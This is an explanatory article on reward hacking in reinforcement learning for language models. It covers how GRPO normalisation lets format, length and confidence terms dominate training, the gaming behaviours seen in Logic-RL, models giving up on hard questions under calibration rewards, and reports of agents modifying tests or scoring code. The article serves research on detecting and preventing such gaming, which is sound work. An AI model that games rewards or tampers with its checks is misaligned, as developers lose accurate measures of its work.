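# How language agents game the added reward terms used in reinforcement learning, and how this is detected during training

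## Reward terms in the training of language agents

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can already predict text and follow instructions, to improve its reasoning, programming and tool use. The reward is often a sum of terms. One term measures whether the attempt succeeded, and others add reward for further things the developer wants, such as a tidy format or a short answer. A model can learn to score well on these added terms without improving in the way the developer intended, and sometimes while getting worse at the task itself.

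### From prompt to update

A language agent is a language model that can issue commands to tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and read the results. Training begins with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem or a bug report. The model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the text so far. Researchers therefore call the model in training the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A rollout is one complete attempt, including tool calls.

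When the rollout ends, a scorer assigns the reward. In mathematics, the scorer can be a few lines of code that compare the final answer with the known one, and in programming it can be a set of tests. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the usual reward as sparse, meaning that every intermediate token gets zero and a single number is given at the end.

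Then comes the update. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the quantity that all these algorithms try to raise, the average reward over the rollouts the policy produces. The direction in which to move the model's parameters works out as

average over rollouts of [ reward × gradient of log(probability of the rollout) ].

The update raises the probability of each rollout, and the reward acts only as a multiplier on the size of that push. The multiplier doesn't record how the reward was earned, so a rollout that earned 1 for solving the problem gets the same push as one that earned 1 in some other way.

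Raw reward makes a noisy multiplier, though. If every attempt at an easy prompt scores about 7, all of them get a strong push and the policy learns little about which was better. Algorithms therefore replace the reward with an advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than the attempts it competes with. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict the reward that the policy should expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which samples several rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average as the yardstick. For a group with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

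Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

If one of four rollouts is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct rollout's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one's is −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Code that divides by three instead of four when averaging the squared deviations would give 1.5 and −0.5.) In basic GRPO, every token of a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so a pointless detour on the way to a correct answer becomes more likely along with the rest of the rollout. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

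*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 16 rollouts on each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That much practice also gives a policy many chances to find shortcuts to a high score.

### Why developers add terms

With several parts, the reward for a rollout is usually a weighted sum:

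R_total = R_main + w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + w_kS_k.

R_main is the main reward, meant to measure success at the task. Each S is a shaping term, a reward added to speed up or steer learning, and each w is its weight. R1-Zero used the simplest version, which added a reward for a correct answer to an equally weighted format reward. The model earned the format reward by enclosing its reasoning in designated tags.

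The name comes from reward shaping, an older practice of rewarding an agent for steps toward a goal. In the DeepMind article *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) warn that shaping can change which policy is best unless it has a special mathematical form called potential-based. The practice has widened in work on language models. Yang and colleagues list terms for length, format, style and readability as well as for progress through a problem, and several of these have little to do with finding the answer sooner.

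One reason to add reward terms is that success can be rare. If no rollout in a group solves the prompt, every reward is zero and equals the group mean, so every advantage is also zero. *RePO* (2025), which proposes a variant of GRPO, identifies this loss of signal as a particular problem on tasks that are much too hard or much too easy. A term that rewards partial progress gives the failed rollouts different rewards, so learning can start.

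Developers also add reward terms to discourage output that people or programs cannot use. R1-Zero reasoned well but sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one line of thought. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a term equal to the proportion of words in the target language. When the company tested this term on a smaller model, it kept language consistency steady, whereas consistency declined during training without it. The term did not visibly reduce performance in mathematics but slightly reduced it in coding. Format terms help programs more than readers. According to *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent training, they let software reliably extract and check the answer. The same survey gives cost as the reason for length terms, since reasoning models can use a great many tokens on redundant thought.

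GRPO can cancel the small weight that a developer gives an added reward term as a precaution, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose a developer adds 0.1 for any answer below some length. In one group of four rollouts, the first is correct but long, the second is wrong but short, and the other two are wrong and long. The rewards are 1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about 1.72, −0.42, −0.65 and −0.65, so the short wrong answer still loses probability. Now suppose that all four rollouts fail on a harder prompt and one of them is short. The rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.0433. The short answer's advantage is 1.73 and the others' are −0.58, the same as if the short answer had been the only correct one. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that on prompts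 where no rollout in the group succeeds, a success on the added term alone earns the full advantage, however small its weight.

### Proxies and gaming

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a developer rewards in place of their real objective. Token count can stand in for concision, and a matching final answer for sound reasoning. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define a proxy gap as the developer's real objective minus the proxy reward for the same output. They argue that early in training, a high proxy score tends to go with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards unusual outputs for which this no longer holds.

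Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies an objective as literally specified without achieving the intended outcome. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses a working definition under which an action is specification gaming if it scores highly and developers or users did not intend it. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything. The term "reward hacking" is used less consistently. Some researchers reserve it for exploits that arise during training, while others apply it to exploits of any evaluation. Here it means specification gaming that exploits either the reward in training or the score in an evaluation.

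A policy games a shaping term or proxy when it raises its score on that term without improving the behaviour the term was meant to encourage. A fall in task performance does not by itself show gaming. DeepSeek's language term slightly reduced coding ability, but it made the text more consistent, as intended, and the company accepted the loss. The policy would have been gaming the term if it had earned the reward by writing almost nothing, in flawless English.

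### A historical example: the boat race

The best-known example of reward gaming involves no language model. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016). The company had been training agents on video games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. People who play it understand that the aim is to finish quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. The game, however, awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

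The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after being knocked over. It learned to turn in a wide circle, timing its movement to hit each target just as it reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players without needing to finish.

Accounts differ on what kind of reward failed. Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. According to OpenAI, the score was the agent's only reward, which makes it a proxy used as the whole reward. Adding a main reward for finishing might not have helped. Suppose the game had given a bonus B for crossing the line and p points per target. A boat can collect B only once, but a circling boat keeps collecting p, so it scores higher once it has hit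 over B/p more targets than the boat that finished. A term that an agent can earn repeatedly will exceed a one-time bonus if the episode lasts long enough.

### Shaping terms and the main reward

Much of the recent concern about reward hacking involves exploits of the main reward. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reported models that raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that hard-code solutions to the automated tests that check their work. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark that plants opportunities to cheat in otherwise honest assignments, found cheating common among current agents. Training appears to contribute. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning.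 In every pair, the later model gamed its task more often, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The comparison cannot show which part of the training reward was responsible.

Unlike rewriting a test, which corrupts the measure of success itself, gaming a brevity bonus usually leaves that measure intact, so the developer can see correctness fall while the bonus rises. Some cases below are harder to interpret because a proxy was the whole reward, with no main reward to compare it against. DeepSeek had a similar problem when training R1 on general requests, such as writing tasks. These had no correct answer to match, so a second model trained to predict human preferences scored the helpfulness of R1's responses. That reward kept rising while R1's performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. The training reward alone would have suggested success. An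 independent measure revealed the problem, meaning a test of the target behaviour that shares neither the scorer nor the formula of the training reward. DeepSeek limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage of training.

An added reward term can do great damage even when the main reward is sound. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on hard mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and an equal reward for any response under 200 tokens. They measured pass@4, the share of held-out problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts. When trained on correctness alone, the model scored 0.634 and its responses averaged 310 tokens. With the brevity bonus, it scored only 0.220 and its responses averaged 9 tokens, because it had stopped working the problems and was filling in the answer template with a guess. A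 still smaller model from the same family was asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. After correctness-only training, it derived the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens, but after training with both rewards it answered 1 in 8 tokens.

Shrinking the length bonus to a weight of 0.1, against 0.9 for correctness, left Qwen3-4B's accuracy at 0.213. Giving the bonus only for correct answers, known as gating, brought accuracy back up to 0.581, with responses averaging 175 tokens. Compared with correctness-only training, the gated bonus made answers 44% shorter and lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. A hard cutoff at 200 tokens is crude, and milder terms may well do less harm. Still, the model, the problems and the length target were the same throughout, and the model largely stopped solving the problems only when the bonus did not depend on correctness. These results raise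 the questions of when an added term helps, when the policy games it, and how a developer could notice during the run.

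## Rewards for answer format

The policy receives a format reward for laying out its response in a prescribed way. In mathematics, the prompt usually asks for the reasoning between one pair of tags and the final answer between another, or for the answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it. A programming task may require a marked code block, and an agent's tool calls need their fields in a fixed order. The layout lets a program find the answer and check it, but the format check covers only the layout, so a policy can often pass it on problems it cannot solve.

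### What the program checks

Most format checks use regular expressions, which are text-search patterns. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A response scores +1 if its tags are right and −1 otherwise. If the format passes, the program checks the answer and adds 2 for a full match, subtracts 1.5 for a mismatch, or subtracts 2 if it finds no readable answer.

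Some checks also look at what the answer contains. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) passes the final answer to SymPy, an algebra program, and gives the reward if the answer parses as valid mathematics, whether or not it is correct.

The format reward can also be much smaller than the answer reward. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a reward of 0.1 for correct format and 1 for a correct answer, with the answer scored only if the format is correct.

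### Seven exploits from the Logic-RL project

Xie and colleagues repeatedly saw seven behaviours under the first, looser rules in Logic-RL. The tightened rules suggest how each behaviour satisfied the earlier ones.

| Behaviour | Likely reason it passed | Later requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with no reasoning section | The rule looked only for an answer | Each tag appears exactly once |
| Reasoning inside the answer tags | The rule ignored what the tags held | The conclusion is easy to extract and read |
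| Guessing repeatedly | Any matching guess could count | Each tag appears exactly once |
| Adding irrelevant nonsense to the answer | The pattern skipped over other text | The conclusion is easy to extract and read |
| Giving a correct answer in a form that defeats extraction | The tags were right even though the contents were unusable | The conclusion is easy to extract and read |
| Returning to the reasoning after answering | The rule ignored the order of the tags | The tags follow a fixed order |
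| Repeating the question, or writing filler such as "thinking process here" | Any text between the tags counted as reasoning | The reasoning is genuine |

The filler phrase comes from the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), which illustrated the layout with the words "reasoning process here" between the tags. A near-copy of the instructions would therefore pass the format check. A correct answer that can't be extracted earns no answer reward, so it counts as gaming only if the response still earned the format point.

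Xie and colleagues call their final reward "nearly unhackable". The claim is most convincing for exploits involving tags, because pattern matching can count tags and check their order but cannot reliably distinguish reasoning from filler. The policy did learn the task, as its average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 0.19 to 0.89.

### Groups with no correct answer

Even with a strict format rule, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can reinforce good format as strongly as it would a correct answer when every answer in a group is wrong.

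Suppose the policy gives eight wrong answers to a hard problem, and four of them earn a bonus of 0.1 for good formatting. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 for the well-formatted answers and −1 for the others. On an easier problem, suppose all eight answers are well formatted and four are correct. The correct answers get a reward of 1.1 and the wrong ones get 0.1. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be ±0.05 for formatting and ±0.5 for correctness, which preserves the tenfold difference that the developer chose.

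This pressure stops once all eight answers are well formatted, because their rewards are then equal. The damage therefore depends on what the policy loses before then. For example, if the well-formatted answers tend to leave out the working, the policy learns to leave it out too.

Dropping the division can also stop a model from learning the format. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to call tools, using a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. After ordinary GRPO, 76.33% of the model's outputs on a tool-use benchmark had the correct format. Without the division, 0% did, and average accuracy was slightly lower, at 29.26% against 30.18%. This may be partly because the correctness reward had six times the range and dominated once nothing rescaled it. But the untrained model got the format right 4.74% of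 the time, so training without the division made it worse, and Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training.

### Normalising each reward separately

Their own method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them up. For correctness c and format f, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = w_c × (cᵢ − mean of c) / (std of c) + w_f × (fᵢ − mean of f) / (std of f).

In the all-wrong group, the correctness part of the advantage is zero for every answer, and the format part is ±1 times its weight. With w_f = 0.1 and w_c = 1, the format part is ±0.1, whereas the correctness part is ±1 in a group with half its answers correct. A further step rescales these advantages across the whole training batch, but it multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The 0.1 has to be in the weight, however. If the format reward itself is 0.1 and its weight is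 1, the normalisation cancels the 0.1 and the advantages return to ±1.

Even a correctly placed weight can leave format with a large influence when few groups differ on correctness. In a batch with 90 all-wrong groups that split evenly on format and 10 groups that split evenly on correctness, a format weight of 0.1 gives format a total contribution of 90 × 0.1 = 9, compared with 10 × 1 = 10 for correctness. Format therefore has nearly half the influence. If no group in the batch splits on correctness, the batch step scales the format advantages back up to ±1.

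In the tool-calling experiment, GDPO did modestly better than GRPO on both accuracy and correct format. With GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.81% accuracy and 80.66% correct format over five runs. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 40.87% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 39.20% with GRPO, and 82.23% correct format, compared with 81.64%. Liu and colleagues also warn that when one reward is much easier than the others, a policy tends to maximise it first, whatever the weights.

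*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, reports a less favourable result. Verma independently built a method that also normalised rewards separately, and tried four versions on a search agent with five reward terms, including answer quality, cost and redundancy. None beat a single combined reward whose secondary terms depended on correctness. Verma attributes this to correlated terms: a thorough search improves the answer but costs more, so the separately normalised terms partly cancelled. The comparison is messy, since one version was unstable and another ran out of memory, but it suggests that separate normalisation is risky because it enlarges every minor term to the same scale as correctness unless the weights reduce it again.

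### Hard problems with an easy format

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, derive when format will dominate even without GRPO's division. They assume a reward of α for a correct answer, β for a wrong but well-formatted one, and γ for anything else. Correct answers must also be well formatted. The expected change to the policy's reasoning is then the sum of two parts:

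(α − β) × P(correct) × [pull towards reasoning that leads to correct answers]

(β − γ) × P(format) × [pull towards reasoning that leads to well-formatted answers].

P(correct) and P(format) are the policy's current success rates on that problem. If α = 1.1, β = 0.1 and γ = 0, and 1% of answers are correct and 60% are well formatted, the weight on correctness is 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 and the weight on format is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, six times as large. With these rewards, the format weight is larger whenever the policy's accuracy is below a tenth of its format rate.

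The weight is one of two factors in each product. If every response already has the right format, the reasoning that leads to well-formatted answers is the same as the policy's current reasoning, so the second pull disappears. The risk is therefore greatest on problems where the policy can easily produce the format but doesn't always do so yet.

Zhou and colleagues point out that making β negative, so that a well-formatted wrong answer loses points, does nothing by itself, because only the differences α − β and β − γ matter. In Logic-RL, a correct response totals 3, a well-formatted wrong one −0.5, and a badly formatted one −3 if its answer counts as missing. The well-formatted wrong answer still beats the badly formatted one by 2.5 points, and by this analysis the format weight is larger than the accuracy weight until accuracy reaches about 71% of the format rate. The policy nevertheless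 learned to solve the puzzles, probably because it mastered the format early and that part of the signal then faded.

Zhou and colleagues derive a correction that divides each part of the reward by the policy's current success rate on that part. This removes P(correct) and P(format) from the two products, so a rare correct answer gets a proportionally larger reward. However, developers have to estimate these rates from the rollouts, and if no rollout is correct, there is no correctness reward to increase.

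### Training on format alone

The simplest way to test what a format reward teaches is to train a model on that reward alone. A small open testbed did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 100 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The prompt asked for step-by-step working and a final answer in tags. Over 100 training steps, the share of responses with the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of this change came in the first 20 steps, by the end of which format had reached 0.968 and accuracy had fallen to 0.060. The prompt included the number 42 in answer tags as an example, and a response that merely copied it would presumably have earned the full reward. This was a single run of a very small model, but the drop in accuracy is too large and steady to look like noise.

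Xin and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with larger models. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already learned from a great deal of mathematics, on 17,000 competition-style problems. For about the first 15 steps, rewarding only format worked as well as rewarding correct answers, and they estimate that this phase accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. The format-only model had barely improved further after 100 steps. They repeated the comparison on other models, averaging accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks.

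| Starting model | Before training (%) | Format reward only (%) | Correctness reward (%) | Share of correctness gain from format alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (OctoThinker version) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
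| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

Both results can be true because the models started with different problems. DeepSeek-Math-7B's initial score of 0.3% almost certainly reflects unusable output more than an inability to do mathematics. Xin and colleagues argue that such models already have the ability and that training brings it out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports part of this account for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, attributing most of the model's apparent gains to adapting to the prompt template, because training only raised the score to what the untrained model achieved without a template. A format reward helps such a model because poor formatting was hiding correct work. The testbed used a model already tuned to follow instructions and measured accuracy by the last number in the response, with or without tags, so poor formatting could have hidden few correct answers.

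The two policies probably also learned the format in different ways. A model trained on many worked solutions normally writes a boxed answer at the end of a derivation, so making the box more likely also makes the derivation more likely. For a half-billion-parameter model, it may be easier to drop the derivation and just write the tags. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, the outcome depends on how much the reasoning that leads to well-formatted answers overlaps with the reasoning that leads to correct ones.

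Results from the Qwen2.5-Math family need extra caution. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic scoring, notes that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Xin and colleagues addressed this concern by testing on newer benchmarks and still found considerable gains, although their reward combined format with length. The table also shows gains outside the Qwen family, but they vary widely, and rewarding format alone improved Mathstral less than half as much as rewarding correctness.

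### Extracting the answer

Accuracy figures in these experiments depend on how a program finds the answer, so a change in format can look like a change in ability. The testbed compared three extractors on 500 responses. A language model that had agreed with 48 of 50 hand labels judged what each response's final answer was. The strict extractor, which read only the answer tags, was nearly always right when it returned something but recovered only 31% of the answers. The lenient extractor accepted the correct number anywhere in the text, and 30% of the answers it accepted were not the response's final answer. The third extractor, which took the last number, was the most accurate overall.

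Strict extraction can make better formatting look like better mathematics. When the testbed used strict accuracy as the training reward, that score rose from 0.100 to 0.270, but most of the gain came from more responses using the tags correctly. The share of responses in the correct format rose from 0.417 to 0.890 over the same steps, while accuracy among those responses (strict accuracy divided by the format rate) rose only from 24% to 30%.

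The last-number extractor was the most accurate, but the policy trained with it solved 32% of 50 test problems, compared with 46% for the untrained model and 48% for the policy trained with the strict extractor. This ranking is weak evidence because there was only one run per extractor and so few problems. It also changed when the testbed sampled responses at random instead of always choosing the most likely next token.

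Larger experiments have the same measurement problem. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on GSM8K with different combinations of rewards, then scored them with strict and flexible extraction. Flexible extraction raised accuracy by 0.012 to 0.020 for five of the combinations but by 0.092 for another. The model trained with that combination often reasoned correctly but put the answer in the wrong tag.

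Flexible extraction can fail too. Verma describes an evaluation with a 512-token limit in which the model ran out of tokens before reaching the answer, and a fallback rule extracted an intermediate number instead. With a higher limit, visible reasoning turned off and only boxed answers accepted, the trained model scored 90.5% and the untrained one 89.5%, a difference within the noise for 200 problems. Verma recommends requiring exactly one box, refusing to guess when it is missing, and comparing values instead of strings, so that 1/2 matches 0.5. Requiring exactly one box also blocks the repeated guessing in the Logic-RL list.

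### Making format a gate

According to Verma, the failure that users report most often in community threads is a maximum format reward with zero accuracy. The proposed fix is to multiply the format and correctness rewards, so that a well-formatted wrong answer earns no more than a badly formatted one. Several rules that developers use could be called gating, but their effects differ. In this comparison, a correct answer is worth 1 and any separate format bonus is worth 0.1.

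| Rule | Correct, formatted | Correct, unformatted | Wrong, formatted | Wrong, unformatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the bonus to every formatted response | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Score the answer only if the format holds | 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pay the bonus only for correct answers | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply correctness by format | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the group of eight wrong answers, scoring the answer only when its format is correct still gives the correctly formatted ones a reward of 0.1 and an advantage of +1. Multiplying the format and correctness rewards, or adding the format bonus only for correct answers, leaves all eight with a reward of zero, so the group has no effect on the policy.

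Pradipta's *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards* shows that the weaker gate gives little protection against other reward terms. Pradipta trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 GSM8K questions with three different rewards, each cancelled entirely when the format was wrong. With only accuracy and format in the reward, the model reached 48.4% on the test set, averaged over five runs. It reached 22.8% and 29.9% with two more elaborate rewards, which added terms for length and repetition and, in one case, for phrases such as "Step 1".

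Multiplying the format and correctness rewards works poorly at the start of training if the model rarely produces the right format. The untrained tool-calling model in the GDPO experiment did so less than 5% of the time, so multiplying would have given it almost nothing to learn from. Verma adds a warm-up in which the model imitates example responses with the answer in the right place. Xie and colleagues instead put the opening reasoning tag at the end of the prompt, which makes the format much easier for an untuned model. Giving a format bonus only for correct answers also avoids the problem, but the scorer must then find correct answers in untidy responses, which brings back the risks of flexible extraction.

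The best experimental evidence for gating a bonus on correctness comes from length bonuses, where Li and colleagues' gate recovered most of the lost accuracy. For format bonuses, the argument relies more on the arithmetic, and an ungated bonus is not always harmful. When the testbed weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3, correct format rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325. The policy could already solve about a quarter of the problems, so many groups would have contained a correct answer for the main reward to reinforce.

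## Rewards for stated confidence

Training on correctness alone gives a policy no reason to admit doubt. A lucky guess earns as much as a sound derivation, and a confident mistake costs no more than a hesitant one. Some developers therefore ask the policy to write a number after its answer, its stated confidence, and add a shaping term that depends on how well the number fits the result. (Certainty computed from the probabilities of the model's tokens is a different quantity, which the policy never writes down.)

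Rewards for stated confidence are meant to make a model calibrated, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error, the usual measure, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. After training with a reward for correctness alone, the model answered 63.0% of test questions correctly, but its calibration error was 0.37 because it stated a confidence above 90% almost every time.

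Calibration error can also be low by accident. The same blanket confidence looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because the model got about 90% of those easier questions right. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On HotpotQA the model's AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance.

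### The Brier and log scores

A scoring rule turns a stated confidence c and a result into a penalty. The Brier score is the squared distance between them, so the penalty is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one. The log score charges −ln(c) for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which grows without limit as a confident answer turns out wrong. Both rules are proper, meaning that a model whose answer has a chance p of being right minimises its expected penalty by stating c = p. For the Brier score, the expected penalty works out as

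p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

A policy that honestly reports its chance of being correct (c = p) removes the first part of the penalty, (c − p)², but leaves p(1 − p). The Brier score was devised for weather forecasters, who cannot reduce this remainder because they cannot change the chance of rain. A policy can reduce it because it writes the answer as well as the confidence. If it writes nonsense and reports zero confidence, both p and the penalty fall to zero.

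If the Brier penalty is the whole reward, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success, stated as 30% confidence, earns −0.21 on average. Even an attempt with a 90% chance, stated as 90%, earns −0.09. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, the highest possible reward. The log score has the same flaw, giving −0.61 on average for the 30% attempt and 0 for the wrong answer. A policy that is certain to be right, and says so, would also earn 0, but it is much easier to be certain of being wrong. Such answers are often called deliberately wrong, though the term refers to what the reward favours and does not imply intent.

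Damani and colleagues saw this happen when they continued training their correctness-trained model on the Brier score alone. Accuracy fell to zero as the model learned to write empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made its calibration perfect. In another version, they applied the reward only to the tokens after the answer, where the model analyses its uncertainty and states its confidence. The policy could no longer collect the reward by giving a bad answer, and accuracy stayed at 62.0%. Calibration error fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, so the stated confidence still barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

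### Conditions for a reward that cannot be gamed

The more common remedy is to reward correctness as well. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, analyse every scheme that pays f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. They call a scheme non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- **Interpretability:** higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
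- **Proper scoring:** for any chance p of being right, stating c = p gives the highest expected reward.
- **Best effort:** the expected reward of an honest policy rises with p, so a better answer always pays.

Proper scoring turns out to imply interpretability, which leaves best effort as the condition that a careless design is likely to break. An honest policy expects to earn

E(p) = p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p).

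The derivative of the expected reward with respect to p is f(p) − g(p), since the other terms cancel when c = p is the best confidence to state. The expected reward therefore rises with p as long as a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Because f rises with confidence and g falls, the gap between them is smallest at a confidence of zero, so a developer only needs to check that f(0) > g(0).

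If a policy receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus k times the Brier penalty, then at zero confidence a right answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0. The scheme is therefore safe only if k is at most 1. A policy that has probability p of being correct, and honestly states p as its confidence, has an expected reward of p − k × p(1 − p). With k = 1 this is p², so an honest attempt has a positive expected reward whenever p is above zero. With k = 2 it is p(2p − 1), which is negative for any p between zero and one half. At p = 0.3, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, while a wrong answer with a confidence near zero earns about 0.

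The log score fails the test at any fixed weight, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. The table gives the expected reward for honest attempts under four schemes. A worthless answer at zero confidence gets a reward of 0 in all of them, so a negative entry means that giving up gets a higher reward than an honest attempt.

| Chance of being right | Brier penalty only | Correctness − 2 × Brier | Correctness − log | Correctness − Brier |
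|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.23 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

With the log penalty, trying a question breaks even at a 65% chance of being right, compared with 50% for the doubled Brier penalty. Both schemes create an incentive to try easy questions and give up on hard ones.

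### Giving up on hard questions

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They used two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and the harder DeepMath-103K, and two versions of HotpotQA, the original and a modified one. Each question in the original HotpotQA comes with ten sources, two of them relevant. The modified version removes two sources from each question. Easy questions lose two irrelevant sources, medium questions lose one relevant and one irrelevant source, and hard questions lose both relevant sources, so the model can answer them only from memory. The accuracies after training were as follows.

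| Reward | Modified HotpotQA: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath | BigMath | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Correctness − Brier | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Correctness − log | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Correctness − 0.19 × log | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
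| Brier only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Log only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the modified HotpotQA, doubling the Brier penalty reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions but by more than half on hard ones. The log penalty reduced accuracy more, as expected from its higher break-even point. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

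A developer watching only total accuracy could have missed the problem. Accuracy on the modified HotpotQA questions rose from 27.9% before reinforcement learning to 28.6% after training with the doubled Brier penalty. It rose from 44% to 53% on easy questions but fell from 27% to 23% on medium ones and from 12% to 10% on hard ones.

The calibration measures were even more misleading, because giving up improved them. With the log penalty, calibration error on this dataset was 0.02 and AUROC was 0.97. With the ordinary Brier penalty, which left accuracy intact, they were 0.06 and 0.75. When a model gives its worthless answers zero confidence, its right and wrong answers are easy to tell apart. Accuracy minus the Brier score, which is the average reward under the safe scheme, ranks the two models correctly. It was 0.05 with the log penalty and 0.21 with the Brier penalty.

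### Schemes that were hackable but did not fail

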